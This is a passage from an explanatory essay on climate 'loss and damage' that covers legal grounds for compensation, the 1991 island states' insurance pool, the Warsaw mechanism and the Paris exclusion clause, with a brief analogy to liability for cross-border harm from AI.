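# Climate loss and damage as a precedent for compensating foreign victims of risky industries

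## Loss and damage, and the difference between liability and aid

When a profitable industry in one country harms people in another, what those people can claim depends on whether the first country broke a rule, whether a treaty requires someone to pay regardless, and whether anyone bought insurance. If none of these applies, they must rely on goodwill. Governments have argued over this question in climate diplomacy since 1991, under the name *loss and damage*. The talks now take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 (the climate convention), whose member states meet at a yearly conference, the COP. So far the harmed countries have obtained a fund that depends on voluntary contributions.

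### What counts as loss and damage

Climate policy has three parts. Mitigation means cutting emissions, for example by replacing a coal plant with wind farms. Adaptation means preparing for the warming that still occurs, for example by raising river embankments against floods. Loss and damage is the harm from climate change that neither avoids. *The Loss and Damage Fund* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2025) gives the example of the Sahel heatwave of April 2024, when temperatures in Mali and Burkina Faso reached 45 degrees Celsius for five days. One hospital in Mali reported 102 deaths in that time. Without human-caused warming, temperatures would have been 1.5 degrees lower.

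"Loss and damage" has no official definition, and its scope depends on politics as well as physical impacts. A 2012 literature review for the climate convention limited the term to impacts in developing countries, according to Yaguma, Chin-Yee and colleagues (2026), in *An interdisciplinary approach to the Loss and Damage fund*. Under that definition, climate damage from a flood in Germany would not count. Yaguma and colleagues also describe a way to classify losses by whether people could have prevented them. Some losses are avoided, for example when mangroves slow coastal erosion or farmers switch crops in time. Others occur even though earlier action, with more money or capacity, could have prevented them. A third group, which includes the melting of a glacier, cannot be prevented by any measure now available.

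Some climate harm is sudden, such as damage from a cyclone, while sea-level rise, desertification and the retreat of glaciers take decades. Relief money tends to go to sudden disasters. Yaguma and colleagues note that humanitarian funding often starts only once a disaster reaches a certain scale, and Franczak (2022), in *Options for a Loss and Damage Financial Mechanism*, judged that countries facing slow losses were "largely on their own". The two kinds of harm also compound each other, since a storm surge reaches further inland when the sea is already higher.

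Economic losses are losses of things that have a price, such as a bridge or a harvest. Even these are harder to count than they look. Ghosh and Kumar point out that the cost of rebuilding a school leaves out the teaching that children miss in the meantime. Non-economic losses include lives, health, territory and culture. Communities in parts of Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Andes regard glaciers as deities, and the loss of such a glacier has no market price.

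A loss can also have several causes. The Indian Sundarbans, a delta region on the Bay of Bengal, are shrinking partly because the sea is rising and partly because a barrage upstream on the Ganges traps the sediment that would rebuild them. Attribution science tries to separate such causes, for instance by simulating a region's weather with and without human emissions and comparing the results.

### Four grounds for payment

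The most demanding ground is reparation for a breach, which falls under the law of *state responsibility*, the rules on what a state owes after it breaks an international obligation. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, set out these rules in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that bound it at the time. It must then end any continuing breach and make full reparation. Reparation can include restitution (restoring what was there before), money for any damage that can be valued, and "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or a formal apology, for whatever the other two cannot make good.

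When an industry pollutes, the state's most important obligation is to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. The standard is *due diligence*, which the International Court of Justice explained in its 2025 opinion on climate change, reproduced in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm, but it does not have to succeed. To prove a breach, a claimant must therefore show that the government failed to take measures within its power, not only that factories abroad emitted carbon dioxide. To get compensation, it must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that failure and the loss. The two states negotiate the amount, or a court sets it if both have accepted the court's authority. The debtor state may not then choose to stop paying.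 The debt accrues interest, and the injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the debtor until the debtor complies. However, no international body collects the money, and the claimant is normally a state, so people who lost their houses depend on their own government to bring the case and pass on the compensation.

*Strict liability* is a duty to pay for harm from an activity even when the activity was lawful and carefully run. According to a United Nations commentary on an early set of such rules, states remain free to carry out risky activities, but the victim across the border should not bear the entire loss. The clearest treaty of this kind between states is the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972). It makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The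 claimant must show the damage and whose object caused it. Good engineering is no defence, but the launching state is excused to the extent that the claimant's gross negligence caused the harm.

The procedure is less strict than the principle. The claimant has a year to file, from the date of the damage or the day it identifies the launching state. If a further year of diplomacy fails, either side can demand a three-member commission, which decides how much would restore the victim to the position it would have been in without the damage. The award binds only if both states have agreed that it will. Otherwise they must consider it in good faith, but the payer can refuse the sum. According to Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Liability Convention (1972)*, states have formally invoked the convention once, over the crash of Cosmos 954, a satellite that scattered radioactive debris in Canada.

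Strict liability can also fall on companies. The International Law Commission's text in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) takes this approach to lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad. Under it, the operator pays without proof of fault and must hold insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, the industry sets up a common fund. If the money still falls short, the *source state*, from whose territory or industry the harm comes, should ensure that more is available. Victims can sue in the source state's courts on terms no worse than its own residents enjoy, so they need not wait for their government to act. The courts or claims bodies fix the sum, and the operator cannot withdraw once it is liable. These principles are recommendations and have force only where states write them into law.

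Insurance pays an amount set by a contract, whether or not anyone is to blame. The policyholder pays a premium in advance and must prove its loss after the event. Under a "parametric" policy, it need only prove that a measured quantity, such as rainfall, passed an agreed threshold. An insurer must honour the policy for events during the period it covers, but it can raise the premium or decline to renew. Unless someone else pays the premium, the people at risk finance their own compensation. Insurance also suits uncertain events better than certain ones such as sea-level rise, and Yaguma and colleagues cite a large literature that finds it inadequate on its own.

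The remaining category is voluntary solidarity, which includes humanitarian relief, development grants and donations to funds. The recipient must show need and meet the giver's conditions, but does not have to prove a breach. The giver decides the amount and may stop giving, subject to any agreements it has already signed. Some of this help comes as cheap loans, which add to a country's debt just as its spending rises and its revenue falls.

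### One flood under each ground

Suppose a river flood does $1 billion of damage in a poor country. It also kills 300 people, whose deaths are not counted in that figure. Scientists attribute 40 percent of the damage to climate change, and 5 percent of climate change to the emissions of one rich source state. The flooded state has paid $10 million a year for eight years for an insurance policy that covers up to $200 million. Donors pledge $150 million and deliver $90 million. These numbers are invented, and the damage is modest compared with real cases. Yaguma and colleagues, for example, give a figure of $30 billion for floods in Pakistan.

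If the flooded state claims reparation and proves that the source state neglected to regulate its industry, a court holds the source state liable only for its own share. Climate change caused 40 percent of the $1 billion in damage, or $400 million, and the source state's 5 percent share of that is $20 million. Even $20 million is more than the breach caused, because it includes damage from emissions that due diligence allowed. To recover the other $380 million that climate change caused, the flooded state would have to bring similar cases against other states.

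No strict-liability treaty for emissions exists. One modeled on the space convention would make each large emitter liable for the whole damage, as that convention does for states that launch an object together. The flooded state could then claim the full $400 million from any one large emitter, which would have to recover the other emitters' shares from them.

| Ground | Money received | What the flooded state gains | What it gives up |
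|---|---|---|---|
| Reparation for a breach | $20 million from one source state, after years in court | A ruling that the source state did wrong, perhaps an apology | Speed and certainty; it gets nothing if it cannot prove the breach |
| Strict liability | $400 million, if the payer honours the award | Payment without proof of carelessness | Any finding of wrongdoing; it also needs a treaty made before the flood |
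| Insurance | $200 million within weeks, after $80 million in premiums | Speed and a contractual right | Everything above the ceiling, and perhaps affordable cover next year |
| Voluntary solidarity | $90 million over two years | Help without a lawsuit or a premium | Any right to the missing $60 million, or to help after the next flood |

A country can collect on its insurance policy, accept relief and still sue, although it cannot recover more in compensation than it lost. But under the 2001 articles, a state loses its claim if it validly waives it, so donors and recipients have reason to read closely any text that comes with the money.

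### How climate conferences write their texts

The climate conferences decide by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes when no state objects. The practice began as a stopgap. Before the first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the small island states and Germany had proposed draft protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries. Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations* recounts that oil exporters, including Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, insisted that the conference adopt protocols only by consensus, which would let them block a strong one. The parties could not agree on the voting rule, number 42 in the draft rules of procedure, so they applied the draft rules without it, according to a document from the UNFCCC, the convention's secretariat.

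Unlike the climate talks, the Basel Convention on hazardous waste allows a two-thirds majority to decide as a last resort, according to a document of the UNCCD, the UN's desertification convention. In the climate talks, an item without consensus returns at a later session. Negotiators failed to finish a text on adaptation in 2026, so under rule 16 it passed to the agenda of the November conference in Antalya, as Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains. For loss and damage, the consensus requirement means that a text on payment can be adopted only if the states that would pay do not object.

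The legal force of a provision also depends on which document contains it. A treaty article binds the states that ratify the treaty, whereas delegates adopt a conference decision at the end of a session and no parliament ratifies it. In its advisory opinion, the Court recognised that a decision can still have legal effect if the treaty makes it binding, or if it expresses the parties' agreement on what the treaty means, in which case it counts in interpretation. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement covers loss and damage, but the clause excluding liability and compensation is in the accompanying decision.

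States negotiate in overlapping groups:

- The Alliance of Small Island States, the first to raise the issue, had 39 members and five observers according to SPREP's *The key players* (2023), a factsheet from the Pacific islands' environment programme.
- The least developed countries, the world's poorest, numbered 46 in a 2023 list by VOA Africa. Timor-Leste held the chair in June 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Negotiating Group Chairs and Coordinators* (2026).
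- The G77 and China is the large bloc of developing countries, with 134 members on the same 2023 list. It includes most small island states, and it also includes oil exporters. Its members have differing interests on climate, so many also speak for themselves or through smaller groups, as the UNFCCC's *Party Groupings* notes.
- Developed countries have no single bloc. The European Union is a party in its own right, and the Climate Policy Info Hub describes the Umbrella Group as a loose coalition of developed countries outside it.

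### Payment without liability

These talks produced a bargain that fits the fourth ground, voluntary solidarity. In *payment without liability*, richer states give money for harm without accepting a legal duty to compensate for it, and they decide how much to give. The Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, agreed in 2022, works on this basis. Recipients don't have to prove whose emissions caused which flood, but they cannot demand further payments. In 2025 the Court gave its view on the separate dispute over whether recipients also keep the right to sue.

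AI raises the same question because it is also a profitable industry whose effects cross borders. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable systems, but people almost everywhere use them or are affected by them. If such a system shuts down a hospital network on another continent, the patients and their government will need to know whether the source state broke a duty of care, whether the company must pay even if it was careful, and who decides the amount. Governments have not agreed on how to answer these questions.

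## From the island states' insurance proposal to the Warsaw mechanism, 1991 to 2013

### The insurance pool of 1991

Vanuatu made the first proposal for compensation on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), while governments were still drafting the climate convention. Industrialised countries would pay into an International Insurance Pool, and small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries would claim on it for losses from sea-level rise. The plan appears as a draft annex in the *Consolidated working document* (1991) of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, the body that negotiated the convention.

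AOSIS wanted a separate fund for measures to prevent damage, such as sea walls. The insurance pool would cover losses from sea level rise that those measures could not prevent. Contributions to the pool would be compulsory, and contributors and claimants would jointly control the authority that ran it.

AOSIS borrowed its formula for dividing the bill from the nuclear liability conventions, which are also discussed as a model for AI. The OECD's *Brussels Supplementary Convention* (1963), in the version that took effect in August 1991, provides up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for each nuclear accident. The plant operator's insurance pays first, the state where the plant stands tops this up to 175 million, and all the member states together pay the rest. They divide half of that last layer in proportion to gross national product and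 half in proportion to the thermal power of their reactors. AOSIS kept the national product half and replaced reactor power with carbon dioxide emissions. A 2007 UNFCCC summary describes the two halves as "ability and responsibility".

The analogy is imperfect because the members of the nuclear convention insure one another. Each pays into the common layer and can draw on it when a neighbour's reactor fails. Under the pool, some countries would only pay and others would only receive, so a rich government had much less reason to join.

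### The formula with two invented states

A contributor's share is the average of its fraction of the group's national product and its fraction of the group's emissions, both from the previous year. Suppose the group has two members, Arden and Brock, with a combined national product of $5,000 billion. They agree on a first contribution of 0.1 percent of that, or $5 billion.

| | Arden | Brock |
|---|---|---|
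| National product | $4,000 billion (80%) | $1,000 billion (20%) |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 600 million tonnes (60%) | 400 million tonnes (40%) |
| Share of the bill | 70% | 30% |
| Contribution | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Contribution as part of own national product | 0.09% | 0.15% |

Brock is the smaller economy but emits more per dollar of output, so it pays more relative to its size. If it had halved its emissions the year before, its share would fall to 22.5 percent and its bill to $1.125 billion. Arden would have to pay the $375 million that Brock saved.

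AOSIS argued that the scheme would give industrialised countries an incentive to limit their emissions, but the formula itself gives them an incentive only to cut faster than each other. In the example, if Arden and Brock both halve their emissions, their shares stay at 70 and 30 percent and neither saves any money. The formula also does not count past emissions. A country that had burned coal for a century and then switched to nuclear power would pay no more than an equally rich country that had never burned any.

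The nuclear states later changed their own weights, and now divide the common layer 35 percent by domestic product and 65 percent by installed nuclear capacity, to put more of the responsibility on the countries that generate nuclear power (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022). With those weights, Brock would pay $1.65 billion.

### Triggers and insured losses

Under the island states' proposal, nobody would have paid anything for at least ten years after the convention entered into force. That happened in March 1994, so the earliest possible contribution would have come in 2004. Even then, contributions would have fallen due only if the average sea level worldwide was rising at an agreed rate. If it was not, the authority would have checked again every five years.

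Claims also required both the rate and the total amount of global sea-level rise to reach agreed figures, and the sea in the insured area to rise by an agreed amount above a local baseline. The claimant had to wait a year after the global figures were met. The draft left the required rate and amounts blank, along with the percentage of national product that the contributors would pay.

The explanatory notes in AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) give the reasons for this caution. People often said that scientists could establish within ten years how far the seas would rise if emission policies stayed the same. The first claim might be decades away, and interest would supply much of the money in the meantime. At 5 percent a year after inflation, a fund grows to 4.3 times its original size in 30 years and to 7 times in 40.

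In the terms of parametric insurance, the sea-level threshold only opened the door. A country still had to prove its loss. AOSIS sorted possible losses by how people respond to a rising sea:

- *Retreat* means abandoning the coast. The pool would cover the losses.
- *Accommodation* means staying and living with the water, for example by raising houses on piles. The pool would cover much of this, provided that the threat was immediate.
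- *Protection* means building dikes or restoring dunes. The separate climate fund would pay.

AOSIS expected climate change to bring stronger hurricanes and surges but conceded that it might not yet be possible to prove the link, so it proposed that the insurance cover at least sea-level rise. Ordinary insurance would put a low price on a small island with almost no economy, although its people would lose their homeland and perhaps the fishing and mineral rights in the 200 miles of sea around it. AOSIS therefore asked for "total economic value", which includes the value of keeping open the option to use something later and the value people place on its existence. Governments and the authority would negotiate the insured sums in advance.

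The draft also protected the payers. It excluded commercially insured property from claims. The authority would assess whether a country could reasonably have avoided the loss, taking into account whether it had the money to do so. If valid claims exceeded the money available, the authority would divide it equitably. Disputes that negotiation could not settle would go to arbitration.

Despite its name, the pool resembled strict liability more than insurance, because industrialised countries would have paid the premiums for coverage of the islands' losses. Claimants would have had a right to payment without any finding of blame, and no climate text since has given them as much.

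### What the 1992 convention kept

The annex stayed in the draft until the committee's last session, in New York in May 1992. According to the United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, negotiators then removed every annex on matters of substance because too little time remained to agree on details before the signing in Rio de Janeiro. Some countries also argued that the convention should not deal with detailed mechanisms at all, a view the island states did not share.

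Lack of time was a real problem for a scheme with so many details unsettled, but cost must have mattered too. The National Security Archive quotes a White House record in which President George H. W. Bush, facing a difficult election, said of climate commitments, "we don't want a big bill at the end of the day".

Two provisions of the convention partly reflect the proposal. Article 4.8 requires the parties to give "full consideration" to actions, including insurance, that would meet the needs of vulnerable developing countries. Small island countries come first on its list of those countries. Article 4.4 requires developed countries to help particularly vulnerable developing countries with the costs of adaptation. Neither provision lets a country claim compensation for a loss it has already suffered.

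Governments largely met their duty to consider insurance by holding meetings. Calliari, Vanhala and colleagues (2020) recount in *Article 8*, a legal commentary, that the first climate conference, in 1995, classed insurance as a form of adaptation that developed countries should support. Expert workshops followed in 2003 and 2007. After those workshops, but before the original proposal was revived, AOSIS observed in a submission that no insurance mechanism had resulted.

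When Fiji, Kiribati and Nauru signed the convention, each declared that it was not giving up any rights under the law of state responsibility for harm from climate change, and that nothing in the convention could be interpreted as departing from the principles of general international law. Papua New Guinea made a similar declaration when it ratified. The texts are in the UNFCCC's *Declarations Status of Ratification of the Convention*.

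The declarations addressed two risks. The first was that an opponent might argue that an island had waived its claim to damages by accepting help with adaptation instead. The second was that the convention's mild duties might replace the ordinary law on reparation, because a treaty on a particular subject can displace the general rules between its members. The declarations record only what these four states understood and do not bind the others, but they make it hard to argue that the four gave up their rights by joining.

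### Bali, Cancun and Doha

The words "loss and damage" first appeared in a conference decision at Bali in 2007. That year AOSIS asked how vulnerable countries would "be compensated" for the loss and damage that adaptation funding did not prevent. The Bali Action Plan, which set the agenda for a new round of talks, listed loss and damage as one topic within adaptation but did not take up the question of compensation.

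In 2008, AOSIS proposed a broader design than the 1991 pool. One part would insure countries against extreme weather, and another would support risk management. A third, the "rehabilitation/compensatory component", would pay for damage from slow changes such as sea-level rise.

At Cancun in 2010, the parties created a work programme on loss and damage under the new Cancun Adaptation Framework. It covered how to assess the risk, existing approaches for dealing with it, and the role the convention should play. Calliari and colleagues think the programme's regional workshops in Addis Ababa, Mexico City, Bangkok and Bridgetown probably helped win over developing countries that were not small islands. Developing countries began to describe loss and damage as "beyond adaptation", while developed countries continued to treat it as part of adaptation and disaster management.

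Before the next decisive conference, in Doha in 2012, AOSIS (2012) again asked for its three components, including the compensatory one. The Doha text was vaguer, promising that the parties would establish "institutional arrangements, such as an international mechanism" at their next conference. Down To Earth's *One step forward, two steps back* describes even this as a last-minute surprise. The text gave developing countries a deadline but no promise of money from developed countries.

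### The Warsaw conference

Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 5,000 people in the Philippines just as the Warsaw conference opened in November 2013. Naderev "Yeb" Saño, the Philippine negotiator, fasted in the hope of a meaningful outcome, and more than 200 supporters joined him.

The G77 and China wanted loss and damage to become a third pillar of the convention, next to mitigation and adaptation. The small islands and the African Group also wanted it to have a dedicated source of funding, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–23 November 2013* (2013). The two demands are linked because donors can say their adaptation money already covers loss and damage if it is part of adaptation, while a separate pillar raises the question of who will pay for it.

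A leaked State Department briefing shows that the United States understood this. Energy Live News' *US to oppose separate UN climate change reparations* (2013) quotes it as "strongly in favour" of an institutional arrangement, as long as it came under adaptation. According to the briefing, a third pillar would make the talks "focus increasingly on blame and liability". The Hindu's *U.S. to oppose mechanism to fund climate change adaptation in poor nations* concluded that Washington would accept the name "loss and damage" but keep the issue inside the existing track, where liability and compensation would be left out.

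The Hindu reported that on the first Saturday of the conference Juan Hoffmeister, the lead negotiator on loss and damage for the G77 and China, threatened a walkout if developed countries kept blocking progress. Those countries still insisted on postponing the subject until after 2015. The National Advisory Board's *G77+China group walk out of Loss and Damage talks* reports that the group left the room at about 3:30 on Wednesday morning. It names the United States, Australia and Canada as the most vocal opponents of a separate mechanism and reports that the European Union resisted more quietly. Meena Raman of the Third World Network, an NGO, told Inter Press Service that the developed countries were using a "postponing tactic".

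Ministers from South Africa and Sweden took over the search for a compromise. On the final Saturday, a day after the conference was due to end, delegates received a take-it-or-leave-it text that would create a mechanism "under the Cancun Adaptation Framework". Fiji, speaking for the G77 and China, accepted every word except "under". Khor reports in *Overview of the Warsaw Conference (COP19) Outcomes* that all the developed countries except the United States were willing to replace that word.

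Delegates then spent an hour in a huddle on the conference floor, with Todd Stern negotiating for the United States and Sai Navoti of Fiji for the G77 and China. Zhu reports in *COP 19 establishes Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage* that the parties kept the word "under" but made the arrangement subject to a review in 2016, which would cover the mechanism's "structure, mandate and effectiveness". They also added a sentence to the preamble acknowledging that loss and damage "in some cases involves more than" what adaptation can reduce. The Philippines put on record its view that the review could also decide to no longer place the mechanism under adaptation.

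### What the mechanism could do

The decision, reproduced in Gender Climate Tracker's *Warsaw international mechanism for loss and damage associated with climate change impacts* (2013), gives the mechanism three functions. The first is to improve knowledge of how to manage the risks, for instance by collecting data and filling gaps in expertise. The second is to strengthen coordination among the organisations already working on the problem. The third is to enhance "action and support", which includes finance, technology and training.

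An executive committee guides this work and reports to the conference every year. The parties gave it ten interim members, two from each of five existing bodies, none of which assesses claims: the committees on adaptation, finance and technology, the expert group for the least developed countries, and a group that advises developing countries on their national reports.

The mechanism had no budget to pay anyone. In paragraph 14 the parties "request" developed countries to provide finance in line with earlier decisions, including the one made at Cancun. At Cancun developed countries had committed to mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in general, so the paragraph added no money to what they had already promised. Developing countries had little reason to rely on that promise. In Warsaw they asked for an interim target of $70 billion by 2016, and developed countries refused.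 The Green Climate Fund, meant to become the main channel for such money, held $6.9 million at the time. Even the secretariat's work for the mechanism depended on funds being available.

| | AOSIS pool, 1991 | Warsaw mechanism, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Sea-level rise | Extreme weather and slow changes |
| Who pays | Industrialised countries, by compulsory levy | Nobody in particular; developed countries receive a request |
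| How much | Estimated claims, divided by formula | No figure |
| What a harmed country can obtain | Payment for a proven loss | Technical guidance, and help in finding support |
| Disputes over payment | Arbitration | None possible, since nothing is owed |

In its first year the committee produced a two-year workplan. The parties approved it at the Lima conference in December 2014 and reaffirmed the committee's role, as the decision text from Gender Climate Tracker shows. At the promised review in 2016, according to Calliari and colleagues, the parties scheduled further reviews, starting in 2019, and ordered a technical paper on possible sources of financial support. Three years after Haiyan, the mechanism had a work programme and a timetable, but countries hit by a typhoon still could not apply to it for compensation.

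### Two readings of Warsaw

Zhu reports that many governments left Warsaw believing they had won their third pillar, because the preamble now acknowledged that some harm lies beyond adaptation. Khor expected a "burst of pent-up energy" as developing countries began to ask for money under the new heading. Outside observers had not expected a mechanism at all, and campaigners counted it as a victory. On this view, the lack of money in 2013 was secondary, because claimants had gained a body that had to report every year and a fixed date for reopening its terms.

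According to the briefing from Washington, the State Department wanted an institution under adaptation to keep the talks away from liability, and it got one. A claim for compensation needs a debtor, a sum and someone to decide disputes, but the parties gave the committee best practices, data and coordination to work on instead. In its closing statement, the Philippines objected that placing the mechanism under adaptation left out the recovery and rehabilitation of communities that had already lost their livelihoods. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin said that the 2016 review might prove "too little, too late" for people already suffering losses.

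The sceptical reading describes the 2013 text better. The text omits the compensatory component that AOSIS had proposed in 2008 and 2012, and a country that lost an island could not have used it to claim compensation from anyone. But technical work does not always suppress demands for compensation. The workshops after Cancun were also technical, and they seem to have helped turn a small-island cause into one that the whole G77 was prepared to walk out over.

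The wording also left the dispute unresolved, with what Calliari and colleagues call a "constructive ambiguity" that let each party interpret the decision in its own way. The United States could still treat loss and damage as part of adaptation, despite the islands' view that it was separate. This ambiguity helped the text pass by consensus, but it also meant that nobody had given up the claim to compensation. Two years later, developed countries went to Paris wanting a written statement that excluded compensation.

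## The Paris clause excluding liability and compensation, 2015

The Paris conference of December 2015 had to produce a climate treaty for every country. Small island states and the least developed countries would not accept a treaty without an article on loss and damage, separate from adaptation. Developed countries, above all the United States, would not accept any text that might lead to liability. *Reading Between the Red Lines* (Burkett, 2016) concludes that both sides more or less held their positions. The island states got Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, and developed countries got paragraph 51 of the accompanying conference decision, the *exclusion clause*, under which Article 8 provides no basis for liability or compensation.

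### Why developed countries refused liability

Burkett describes the fear of unlimited liability as one of the thorniest issues in the talks. The nuclear convention that AOSIS had borrowed from in 1991 limited what states would pay for each accident, but the claims developed countries feared in Paris had no limit. In the invented flood example, a source state with 5 percent of the emissions owed $20 million for one flood, so it would owe $20 billion for a thousand similar disasters. Claimants might also seek compensation for damage from historic emissions, which no government can now reduce.

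President Obama also wanted to join the agreement without the consent of a hostile Senate, which he could not have done if the text had created new financial obligations. As Calliari and colleagues recount, Secretary of State John Kerry said that any reference to liability and compensation would have killed the deal. The threat was credible because the United States had signed the previous climate treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, but never ratified it.

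A constraint of this kind also helps a negotiator, who can refuse a concession by pointing to the legislature. In a chapter of *Loss and Damage from Climate Change*, Calliari draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam's work on this effect and argues that it forced AOSIS to put its responsibility claims aside. The islands had to choose between a treaty without liability and one that the United States would probably not join.

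Developed countries also feared the precedent. According to the World Resources Institute's *When Adaptation Is Not Enough*, many wealthier countries thought that an open-ended text might create legal liability for harm from climate change. A claimant might have cited even a vague article years later in a different court, because lawyers use treaty texts as evidence of what states accept as law.

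### How the text changed

At the Lima conference a year earlier, governments had not agreed on whether the new treaty should mention loss and damage. They left several options in the annex to their decision, as *Adapting the Paris Agreement* (2016) notes. According to Calliari's chapter, developed countries tried to move the subject into a conference decision, or else into the same article as adaptation. Burkett adds that the United States and Australia would have preferred to leave it out of the treaty or confine it to the Warsaw mechanism's narrow mandate.

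IISD's day-by-day record of the talks, *Paris Climate Change Conference* (2015), reports that on 3 December the island state of Tuvalu complained that negotiators had held no substantive discussion of loss and damage, and asked them to restore text that kept it as an independent article. Burkett, citing a news report of 6 December, writes that the United States then signalled it could accept loss and damage in the agreement if the text did not expose wealthy countries to compensation claims.

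American and island negotiators held talks at the start of the second week, which Kerry called a "meeting of the minds". James Fletcher, a minister from Saint Lucia, explained that the islands believed international law already gave them ways to seek compensation. They could therefore help to calm the United States and the European Union, provided that "we do not give up any rights that we presently already have". The islands would give up little by accepting an exclusion limited to the new article.

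The formal talks lagged behind. Ministers from Bolivia and Sweden led the consultations on the subject and reported no convergence on institutions, so the draft of 9 December, which the Russian site Ekogradmoscow reposted, repeated the text from the first week. The G77 and China again called for a distinct article. At nine the next evening, the French presidency issued COP 21's *Draft Paris Outcome* (2015), with a short and a long version of the article. In the short version, the parties would only recognise that loss and damage was important. The long version contained both duties and the exclusion of liability and compensation.

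| | First-week text, repeated on 9 December | Long version, 10 December | Adopted text, 12 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | Own article, or part of adaptation | Own article, final placement open | Own article |
| Liability | No exclusion | Exclusion inside the article; existing rights preserved | Exclusion in the decision; no mention of existing rights |
| Money | Support through the convention's financial mechanism; "adequate support" in the finance article | Parties "shall" enhance support; nothing in the finance article | Parties "should" enhance support; nothing in the finance article |
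| People displaced by climate change | A coordination facility | Two weaker options, in the decision | A task force, in the decision |

On 10 December the exclusion appeared only in the version that imposed duties, which developed countries had most reason to fear. Two days later, developed countries had secured both the exclusion and a weaker verb. The island states got their separate article and kept the exclusion out of the treaty itself, but they lost every reference to a source of money. Among developed countries, Australia had opposed the displacement facility, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France had been open to it.

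The conference adopted the package at 7:26 p.m. on 12 December. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Caribbean Community, welcomed the separate treatment of loss and damage. Nicaragua complained that the presidency had not let it speak before adoption, and asked for text that would allow a compensation fund based on historical responsibility. In its closing analysis, IISD called the separate article a "win" for many small islands. It said the exclusion of liability and compensation disappointed many, because insurance alone cannot cover the costs.

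### Article 8, paragraph by paragraph

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates an obligation, "should" makes a recommendation and "may" gives permission. Article 8, as printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), has five paragraphs:

1. The parties "recognize the importance of averting, minimizing and addressing" loss and damage. Calliari and colleagues think that "recognize" creates no binding obligation. They also point out that earlier decisions used only the verb "address", which concerns harm that has already happened. The two added verbs bring in prevention, so a government can present a flood warning system as action on loss and damage.
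2. The Warsaw mechanism "shall" come under the authority of the Paris Agreement's member states, who "may" strengthen it. This is a binding "shall", but it settles who supervises a committee.
3. Parties "should enhance understanding, action and support", where appropriate and "on a cooperative and facilitative basis". "Support" in climate texts usually includes finance. However, this paragraph is addressed to all parties, so a poor country has the same recommendation to follow as a rich one.
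4. The areas of cooperation "may include" eight subjects, among them early warning, slow changes, irreversible losses, insurance and non-economic losses. Several of them overlap with the treaty's article on adaptation.
5. The mechanism "shall collaborate" with other expert bodies. This is the only other binding verb in the article, and it too applies to the mechanism.

No paragraph defines loss and damage, which left the ambiguity of Warsaw in place.

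Article 9(1) of the Paris Agreement says developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing countries for mitigation and adaptation, but does not mention loss and damage. A country can still ask for money for a storm shelter or a warning system, since these also count as adaptation, but it has no equivalent claim for a village already lost to the sea. Calliari and colleagues report an argument by Roberts and co-authors that Article 9(4) offers a link to loss and damage, because it gives priority to especially vulnerable countries, which also have the greatest losses. But that paragraph governs how donors should balance money between adaptation and mitigation, so it is a weak basis for funding loss and damage as a third category.

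The decision also brought some practical gains. Paragraph 47 continued the Warsaw mechanism past its 2016 review. Developing countries had worried that the parties could use the review to end it. Paragraph 48 created a clearing house for information on insurance. The least developed countries had wanted a tool that could also help finance recovery, but according to Calliari and colleagues the result was a website.

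### The words of paragraph 51

Paragraph 51 is a single sentence in which the conference "agrees" that Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or ...". Each part of this wording affects the scope of the exclusion.

- "Agrees" records a shared understanding. In the paragraphs just before it, the conference "decides" and "requests", verbs that set work in motion. Here nobody has to do anything.
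- "Article 8" limits the subject to one article. The sentence does not cover the rest of the Paris Agreement, the 1992 convention or the general law between states.
- "Does not involve" means that Article 8 itself contains no duty to pay.
- "Or provide a basis for" goes a step further. A claimant cannot use the article as the foundation for such a duty, for example by arguing that a government which has promised to "address" loss must compensate for it.
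- "Any" was missing from the draft of 10 December. It closes off attempts to distinguish between kinds of liability, such as that of states and that of companies.
- "Liability or compensation" covers two different ideas, neither of which the decision defines. International lawyers often use "liability" in the sense of strict liability, whereas compensation is a form of reparation for a breach. With both words in the sentence, Article 8 supports neither kind of claim.

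Governments had used the same pair of terms earlier, in Principle 13 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, where they said they would develop international law on "liability and compensation" for environmental damage across borders. Paragraph 51 makes it hard to present Article 8 as fulfilling that promise.

### How far the clause reaches

The parties put the clause in paragraph 51 of a conference decision, but governments ratified only the treaty. Burkett argues that such a decision is binding only if the treaty contains a "hook" that gives it legal force, and that the treaty has no hook for this one. On this point alone, a claimant could say that the clause is only a political statement.

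That argument does little to help the claimant, because a conference decision can still guide how a treaty is interpreted. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the context of a treaty includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with its conclusion. Paragraph 51 fits that description well, because the same governments adopted it by consensus in the same minute as the treaty. A judge who had to decide whether "addressing" loss and damage includes paying for it would have a clear answer, which is that it does not.

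The limitation to Article 8 matters more. Suppose that the flooded state from the earlier example finds a court with authority over a source state and makes three arguments:

| Argument | Effect of paragraph 51 | What the claimant still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
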